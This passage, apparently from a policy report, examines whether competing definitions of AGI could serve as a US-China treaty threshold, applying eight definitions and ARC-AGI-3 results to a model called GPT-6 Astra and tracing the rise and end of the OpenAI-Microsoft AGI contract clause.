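The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before Astra, and may underestimate the pace of progress. The same survey asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. But even if the milestone arrives in half the time the experts expect, it is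 still about twelve years away, while Brockman and Huang think AGI is already here.

A treaty could not copy the institute's definition unchanged. Requiring a system to be commercially available would exempt any system a government kept secret, and the cost condition would exempt a system that was too expensive to sell but that an army could afford.

Some economists would look for evidence of AGI in market prices. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that every extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by about a point, so investors who expected AI to bring 10 per cent growth would push real rates to around 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Real rates reflect what investors expect, and investors would not know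 about a model that a state had hidden.

### Definitions based on mental performance

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. "Emerging" systems match or slightly beat an unskilled person, "competent" ones match at least the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" ones reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "superhuman" ones outperform everyone. Each level can apply to a narrow field or to a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 ChatGPT counted as emerging AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that competent AGI is closest to what people had earlier meant by the term, and that no public system had reached it.

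Under the DeepMind paper's definitions, a ban on "AGI" would already have covered the chatbots of 2023, so a treaty would have to name a rank. Someone would also have to choose the tasks, because the paper has no fixed list. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which would place it near the top of the paper's scale in mathematics. On Epoch's office tasks, it fell below the standard for a competent employee. Its overall rank therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers include.

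*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, scores AI systems on a scale where 100 per cent represents a well-educated adult. It groups the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people into ten equally weighted domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and assesses them with tests adapted from those designed for humans. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

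Astra has no published score. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) would reach about 70 per cent in September 2026, but AI hasn't improved in a straight line and this is only a guess.

The main weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found was in storing new long-term memories. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, a system that was perfect in the other nine but remembered nothing from one day to the next would score 90 per cent. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes when it runs out of room in its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and to search what came before. Testers would have to decide whether these notes count as memory, which could change the score by up to ten points. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores what it learns in its network or on a scratchpad is a detail,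 but his interviewer suspected that continuous learning might be what separates today's models from AGI.

The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that year. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. A panel chosen by mutual agreement will judge the results.

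Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks and human experts two more. The remaining four are at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. A system that passes eight must do at least two things that almost nobody can, while a well-educated adult would fail the test badly. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, so he has put his name to both a standard for AGI that an educated adult meets and one that only a group of exceptionally gifted people could meet.

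The judges have not ruled on Astra. According to an unsigned online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, Marcus counts one or two of the tasks as done, but this is weak evidence of his view and no evidence of theirs. The task Astra is most likely to have passed is the last on the list, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it.

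The AGI Society distinguishes abilities spread across several AI systems from the abilities of any one of them. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. A treaty that forbade "a system" with general ability would have to deal with a developer that kept separate models for mathematics, programming and negotiation and connected them when needed.

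Forrester applied its own definition to Astra and concluded that AGI had arrived. In August 2025 its analysts had defined AGI by three capabilities (learning, collaborating and building tools) and expected it to come in stages. They found that Astra had built its own tools, could collaborate a little, and had taught itself unfamiliar games, although it forgot what it had learned when the session ended. They therefore called it "barely competent" AGI. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year in advance. But its first stage requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which leaves out most of what other people mean by "general". Forrester also sells advice on preparing for AGI.

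### Learning efficiency and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

François Chollet based his 2019 definition on learning efficiency because a developer with enough training data can train a system to almost any level of skill at a task. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to find out the rules and what counts as winning. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

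ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two test setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and between steps keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The setup adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

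| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose that a treaty banned any system scoring above 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would exceed that limit at every setting with the adapted setup and at none with the standard setup. If the limit were 50 per cent, the results would still conflict, because Astra would exceed it in the standard setup at only the three highest of the six settings. All twelve runs would fall on the same side of the limit only if it were below 17.5 per cent, which would also ban far weaker models, or at least 99.9 per cent, which would ban nothing.

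There are good arguments for both setups. ARC Prize prefers the standard one for comparing companies because every model faces the same conditions, and it believes that a future AGI should need nothing more. OpenAI had argued against relying on the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which showed an earlier model solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Any developer can turn on the features that the adapted setup uses. Astra's best run with them cost about $18,800, compared with about $26,100 for its best standard run.

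The adapted setup looks like the right choice for a treaty about danger, because a state that wanted to use Astra against a rival would be unlikely to handicap it first. But then no score would be final. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a setup that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. A model could comply with an 80 per cent limit on the day of its release and break it months later because a company in another country had written better software for running it, even if the model's developer had done nothing in the meantime.

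"As efficiently as a human" also leaves open what to count. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. By that measure it learns these games faster than people do, but it does much worse on cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses. At that rate, Astra's best run cost as much as nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

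When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it held to this after Astra's result, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but not many other aspects of AGI.

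So the benchmark can show that a system falls short of AGI, but not that a system has reached it. A treaty that relied on it could never establish that a state had crossed the AGI threshold.

The test also saturated about six months after its release. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. ARC Prize is already working on a harder successor, which is sensible for research but awkward for a treaty, since the two governments would have to agree on a new limit for each version.

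Scores are unstable in smaller ways too. The Next Web recounts that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and then back to 4.2, and a competitor's mathematics score fell by almost ten points before recovering half of the loss. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. Two respected averages over many benchmarks also disagreed about which company had the most capable model on sale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first on Epoch's capabilities index, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On the Artificial Analysis index, which OpenAI included in its own launch post, Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2, and Astra barely beat its predecessor.

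### Eight definitions applied to Astra

| Definition of AGI | Test | Astra's result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outperforms people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | None agreed; Epoch's 11 work tasks come closest | 65% on average, below employee standard | Not shown |
| Can build a $1 billion company (Huang, March 2026) | Building one | Not tested | Unknown |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | Majority view of a forecasting panel | No vote; fell short at Epoch's work | Very probably not |
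| Competent at most mental tasks (Google DeepMind's ladder) | No fixed list of tasks | Not tested as a whole | Unknown |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten mental domains | Adapted psychological tests | Not tested | Unknown |
| Does eight of ten listed tasks | Panel of judges | No ruling; Marcus reportedly counts one or two | Not yet |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as people | ARC-AGI-3, which can only rule AGI out | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on setup | Not shown |
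| Learns, collaborates and builds tools under supervision | Analysts' judgement | Barely over the line | Yes |

Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, asking which kinds of definition would support the claim that existing systems were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Only performance-based definitions did. Economic definitions gave no clear answer because there was a lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did the scoring and nobody has yet repeated it independently, but Astra's results more than a year later look much the same.

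A defender of the AGI line could find some support in the table. Only the least demanding definition produces a "yes", and nobody who ran a demanding test concluded that Astra had passed it. If the United States and China had both used any of the stricter definitions in September 2026, they would probably have agreed that Astra was still permitted.

But a government that wanted a dispute would not have needed a strict definition. China could have quoted the president of the company that built Astra, the head of the company that supplied its chips, and a consultancy that had published its criteria in advance. The United States could have cited ARC Prize, Epoch and Marcus in response. Neither would have had to invent anything, and Astra would have been in the disputed zone described earlier, though toward its lower end.

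The range of systems that meet some definitions of AGI but not others is also growing. On ARC-AGI-3, an attempt to measure one of these definitions, AI went from almost zero to a full score in half a year, while the forecasters' median date for the most demanding milestone is more than two decades away. Even if AI reaches that milestone much sooner than forecast, many generations of models will probably come out after AI has met the loosest definitions and before it meets the strictest.

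The rows marked "unknown" are the easiest to fill in. Hendrycks and colleagues have published a method, and applying it to Astra and a leading Chinese model would cost little by either government's standards. If American and Chinese testers each scored both models separately, using their own setups, the gap between their results would show how much of the disagreement over "AGI" a shared test could remove.

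## What happened to the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had no agreed test for AGI either, yet their contract gave the word legal force from July 2019 until April 2026. During that time, if OpenAI had declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology, a share of OpenAI's income, or both. The companies reportedly rewrote the clause twice before removing it, and OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force. Most of the clause dealt with who would own AGI. Only a small part, the part closest to a treaty, tried to stop anyone from building it.

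### An easy promise in 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) planned to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would pay for the effort to build AGI, and that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything. OpenAI, which was founded to benefit the public, could thus take Microsoft's money to build AGI without promising AGI to Microsoft.

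The companies described AGI in two ways. Brockman's announcement said that an AGI would master a field of study as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract used the charter's test of economically valuable work, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The public could not compare the two until 2026, when the 36-page contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A system that had mastered every academic field could have met the public description but not the binding one, because it might still do worse than people at most paid jobs.

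OpenAI stated on its website that "The board determines when we've attained AGI". The same page, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, excluded any such system from Microsoft's licences. Gizmodo pointed out that six people would have made the AGI decision in November 2023. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Microsoft could have kept the models it already had but risked losing every later one. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

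Microsoft had agreed to let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Emails from the Musk case, reviewed by GeekWire, fit that account. Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI research, wrote in early 2018 that he had visited OpenAI a year before and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". In 2019 the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, found that OpenAI's other safeguard, a cap on investors' profits, was higher than the value of 90 per cent of public companies. She expected Microsoft's main return to come from OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud.

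Microsoft also had some protection. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as changes to the company's structure. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent of the money, so it effectively had a veto, which became important six years later.

### The $100 billion criterion

By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and the charter's definition of AGI left much to the judgement of six people. The companies' agreement of that year reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.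 The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

The amount was close to what Microsoft hoped to make. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's coverage of the trial.

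The criterion is an odd measure of intelligence. A modest chatbot could pass the financial half if enough people paid for it, while a brilliant system whose owner gave its discoveries away would fail. The criterion makes more sense as a way to protect investors, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until its systems were able to repay Microsoft in full. A declaration would therefore have done Microsoft much less harm. It was also years away, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

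The profit criterion still required judgement. OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits, and the two companies could disagree about a forecast as easily as about intelligence. It is also unclear how the criterion related to the board's power. In The Information's account, AGI required meeting the profit threshold, whereas Ticong describes the threshold as a second way for Microsoft to lose access. The 2023 agreement was not public, so the criterion is known only from press reports.

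When the companies needed a vague term to be safer to rely on, they tied it to money, which they cared about and could measure. Two governments could not use this solution, since a secret military system earns no money.

### The dispute of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon its capped-profit structure. It needed Microsoft's approval; Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, later testified that Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions" covered the change. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI, so each company had leverage over the other, and the talks lasted most of a year. According to Fortune (2025), they were the main obstacle to the restructuring, and they reportedly caused significant tension.

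A declaration of AGI would have excluded OpenAI's newest models from Microsoft's licence, letting OpenAI sell them through any partner. But OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft's data centres and couldn't restructure without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft would almost certainly have sued, and American courts generally expect a company with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. If the profit test applied, OpenAI was far from passing it. Any of these reasons would explain why the board didn't declare AGI, so its silence is weak evidence that the definition was what stopped it.

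Both companies were also playing down the idea of an AGI milestone. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed declaring one as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reports. He preferred to wait for the world economy to grow at 10 per cent a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Such a late threshold suited Microsoft, which stood to lose from an early one. In March OpenAI wrote that the first AGI would be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" and that it no longer expected a sudden moment when AI became world-changing, though its contract still depended on such a moment.

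### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025, with 45 days to agree on final terms, and announced those terms on 28 October. In the joint statement, OpenAI (2025) accepted that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and held about 27 per cent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

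The panel took away OpenAI's power to decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but the change to Microsoft's rights probably did more to calm the dispute. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so after October a declaration could no longer cut Microsoft off from what could be OpenAI's most valuable technology.

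A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use the models. Microsoft would also have lost its rights to confidential research methods, though those were due to expire in 2030 anyway. Its biggest loss would probably have been the revenue share, because OpenAI paid it about 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Reuters, and these payments would essentially have stopped.

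A verified declaration would have let OpenAI keep about an additional $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue. Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it would have recovered a little over $500 million of that through the value of its shares if the money stayed in the business, leaving it with a net loss of about $1.5 billion. The shared ownership therefore reduced the conflict between the companies' financial interests by about a quarter but did not remove it.

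Neither company disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what definition it would apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how verification would work. A panel applying the charter's wording would have had to decide which jobs count and what "most" means, the same questions that make the charter hard to apply to Astra. No declaration reached the panel, so there is no evidence on whether experts could have answered these questions.

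The October agreement also replaced the ban on Microsoft developing AGI with limits on computing power. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others, but the limits would apply to its models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared. The companies gave no figures, saying only that the limits were significantly larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

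### From October to the end of the clause

Late in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. The clause was then in force, and the remark seemed to be what Microsoft had feared since 2019. But no formal declaration followed, and the revenue share continued.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, much of it from Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their relationship had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, "remains the same", but they did not give the definition.

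Reuters, in a column published after the funding round, called a dispute almost inevitable because the agreement was so opaque and the sums so large. It compared the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pass the cost of hurricanes and other disasters to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bond covered. The industry has since moved toward triggers anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of drug companies similarly tie later payments to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

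Wind speed is a proxy for damage, and it has the same weakness as a limit on training compute. A storm can bring strong winds to the weather station and do little damage, or miss the station and devastate a city. Investors accept these errors because they can price them in, and a bond that sometimes pays out wrongly is still worth buying. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would have less room for such errors.

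Amazon's contribution to the February funding could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI, according to a report by The Information that Reuters cites. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that would stop when it reached AGI, because he considered AGI a "near-term thing".

On 27 April 2026, the companies amended their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

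The statement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman has since confirmed this. Siegler reports that when Brockman was asked at Astra's press briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. OpenAI's web page *Our structure* once gave the board the final say on when AGI has arrived, but it no longer explains who decides.

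| What depended on AGI | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declared, a panel verified | Nobody |
| Microsoft's rights to later models | Ended at AGI | Ran through 2032 regardless | Run through 2032, not exclusive |
| Rights to research methods | Not published | Ended at AGI or in 2030 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Not published | Ended at AGI | End in 2030, with a cap |
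| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred if it used OpenAI's research | Allowed, with compute limits if it used OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

With each change, less depended on the term "AGI", and the companies eventually replaced it with dates and a sum of money. Microsoft no longer risked losing its income to a declaration that AGI had been reached, and OpenAI knew the most it would have to pay, which is useful to a company preparing to go public. Reuters had warned that such a large shift in OpenAI's finances would matter to a public share sale.

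Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" on 3 September, a little over four months after the word had lost its contractual force. That loss may partly explain the timing, but Astra was also much more capable than the models of 2025. Altman had already made a bolder claim while the clause still applied, though OpenAI never made the claim in the form that would have had contractual consequences.

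### The contract and a treaty

Under a treaty, the incentives would mostly be reversed. OpenAI gained from saying that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft from denying it. A state bound by a ban would gain from denying that it had reached AGI, and its rival would make the accusation. OpenAI would have wanted to show the October panel its best evidence to prove its claim, whereas an accused state would want to hide its evidence, and the accuser might never have seen the system. That panel is therefore a poor model for a treaty, even if it would have worked well for the companies.

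Microsoft's promise not to build AGI with OpenAI's research is a better comparison, because Microsoft was in the position of a state under a ban. It could have kept building stronger models while denying that any was AGI. The companies' decision to replace that promise with compute limits only weakly supports the case for treaties that limit measurable quantities. The limits were secret and set far above current practice, and the companies' public terms stopped mentioning them six months later, so nobody knows whether they would have restrained Microsoft.

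The companies could also drop the term "AGI" without losing much, because they were mostly arguing about money. To divide money, two parties need a trigger that both can see, such as the end of 2030, and it doesn't much matter whether it is the right one. But a date doesn't measure how dangerous AI has become. If two governments agreed to build no AI system above a certain size until 2030, they would know exactly when their promise ended, but the date would give them no reason to think it was safe to continue.

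In 2019 OpenAI excluded AGI from its licences, partly so that an investor would not control it. OpenAI gave up that protection in the bargaining, and by October 2025 Microsoft had rights to models built after AGI. California's and Delaware's attorneys general spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI about the restructuring, but the final terms were a deal between two companies with a common interest in growth. A treaty between the United States and China would have a similar weakness, because the two governments could relax a limit whenever it suited both of them, even though the limit also protected everyone else.

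Courts and shared ownership made the companies' dispute much easier to contain than one between rival states would be. If OpenAI had declared AGI on poor grounds, a judge would eventually have settled the matter, and Microsoft could have collected damages. Even so, the two partners took about ten months to agree on the October terms. Rival states, with neither courts nor shared ownership to rely on, would probably take longer, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

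The clause's history is also relevant to the proposal to sign a treaty first and define AGI later. Microsoft gave away the right to decide whether AGI had been reached because it thought AGI would never come, and the clause became a source of conflict once AGI looked possible. A government might likewise sign a ban because it considers AGI remote, and it would then have the strongest reason to reinterpret or abandon the ban just when the ban began to matter. Supporters of an early signature can reply that the 2019 clause, though vague, probably gave OpenAI bargaining power in 2025 that it could not have obtained by then. Both points seem right. An early promise is easy to get and may be useful later, but its value depends on the signatory still needing something from the other side, as OpenAI and Microsoft needed each other.

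Microsoft could dismiss Altman's podcast remark because the contract gave effect only to a declaration. Two governments bound by a treaty would find such a remark harder to ignore. No state will formally declare that it has broken a ban, so a treaty would have to attach consequences to something else. Unless its drafters specified what counted, one government could treat a boast by a chief executive in the other country as an admission that the ban had been broken.

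## What Washington and Beijing mean by their words for advanced AI

Drafters defining a treaty threshold would need terms that mean the same thing in Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But China's published list of what the leaders agreed does not mention the new name, and the American government uses it for every kind of AI, including the most ordinary.

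### "Super Intelligence" in American law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

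Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever a federal statute already counts as artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, so a program that recommends films fits the definition as well as GPT-6 Astra does. The order's stated reasons are much narrower and concern "today's frontier systems", which, according to the order, do far more than imitate separate parts of human intelligence.

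The definition may change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced systems, the term could distinguish them from other AI. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed economic growth and argued against new international institutions. Given those priorities, he is unlikely to propose a definition that would work as the threshold for a ban.

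Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on the day of the order. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Accord can use a very broad term because it applies only to its signatories. A treaty banning a kind of system would also have to cover developers not on any list, including secret government projects.

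Not all American officials have accepted the new name. Giella found "SI" and "AI" side by side on federal websites. The State Department, for example, calls a supply-chain initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then writes "AI" four times further down the page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

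Lieu was defending the older meaning, which the campaign for a ban depends on. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the Sanders–Casar bill as a ban on one type of AI. Six days after the article appeared, the president issued an order that gave almost the same name to all types. The bill defines its own terms, so the order doesn't change what it would prohibit. But an American who now hears that a senator wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think he wants to ban chatbots.

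### *Tongyong rengong zhineng*

Translators usually render the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as "AGI". *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, or suitable for many purposes. The phrase can therefore mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, a model that can do many different jobs, as ChatGPT could in 2022. Chinese writers often use the same phrase for the "general-purpose AI models" that the European Union's AI Act regulates, hundreds of which are already on the market.

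The ambiguity extends to statements by China's top leaders. In April 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Communist Party's Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, foster an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. If the phrase means AGI, the Politburo was endorsing the goal that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had set themselves. If it means general-purpose AI, the Politburo was telling officials to take chatbots seriously. Either meaning fits the sentence, and the official summary did not define the term.

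A policy that the city of Beijing issued the following month is easier to interpret. In it, *tongyong rengong zhineng* almost certainly means general-purpose AI. The title describes measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the contents cover computing power, training data, applications and regulation. One heading refers to building a system of "large models and other" *tongyong rengong zhineng* technologies, which counts large language models as examples. An official who regarded AGI as a distant goal would be unlikely to write that.

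Some Chinese researchers use the phrase in the stronger sense. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, one of the city's best-known institutes, has the same words in its Chinese name. Its head, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer scientist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020. He has long argued that large language models are not a route to general intelligence, and he compares them to parrots. The city's policy, however, applies the phrase to these models.

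Scholars of Chinese policy have translated the phrase both ways. In a 2022 study of China's paths to "general" AI, William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took the ambition to build general intelligence seriously. Other analysts warn that translating every official use as "AGI" makes Beijing look more committed to a race than its documents show. Both may be right, because they mostly study different people. Hannas and colleagues read scientific papers, whose authors often mean human-like intelligence, while the warning is about officials, who usually want industries to adopt AI.

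Chinese has clearer words for what lies beyond AGI. *Chaoji zhineng* means superintelligence and is the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and *chaoji rengong zhineng*, artificial superintelligence, the ultimate goal. A literal translation of Washington's new name would make Chinese officials use a word that still means something far more capable than people in Chinese.

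A treaty would probably have equally authoritative English and Chinese texts. Suppose the English text banned "artificial general intelligence" and the Chinese text banned *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If the Chinese term were read as "general-purpose AI", China would have promised to stop making products that its own cities subsidise, so its lawyers would insist on the narrower reading. If relations worsened, an American lawyer could quote Beijing's 2023 policy to argue that every large Chinese model was a breach by China's own usage. International law presumes that a treaty's words mean the same in each language. When the texts differ, it requires interpreters to look for the meaning that best reconciles them, but that rule is little help when no court has the power to apply it.

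### The agreements of September and November 2026

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments published separate accounts of the same deal. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for "SI incidents". *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two descriptions of the dialogue are otherwise almost identical.

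The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's eight items include the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo but no agreement on terminology, and China did not adopt the term in its own account of the visit. Xi may have gone along with his host's preference in conversation, or the White House may have overstated a polite remark.

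The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less reliable source, uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Since the naming order, this could mean that Trump talked to Xi about machines far more capable than people, or about AI in general.

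China's account is broader in scope and less definite about what anyone agreed. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua did not present this as a joint commitment. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, had already said that AI should always remain under human control.

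The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on his return. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said the agreement was about launching any "major military operation". Xi's remarks on AI, as Xinhua reported them, did not mention military decisions.

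| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name for the technology (September) | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Not among the eight items |
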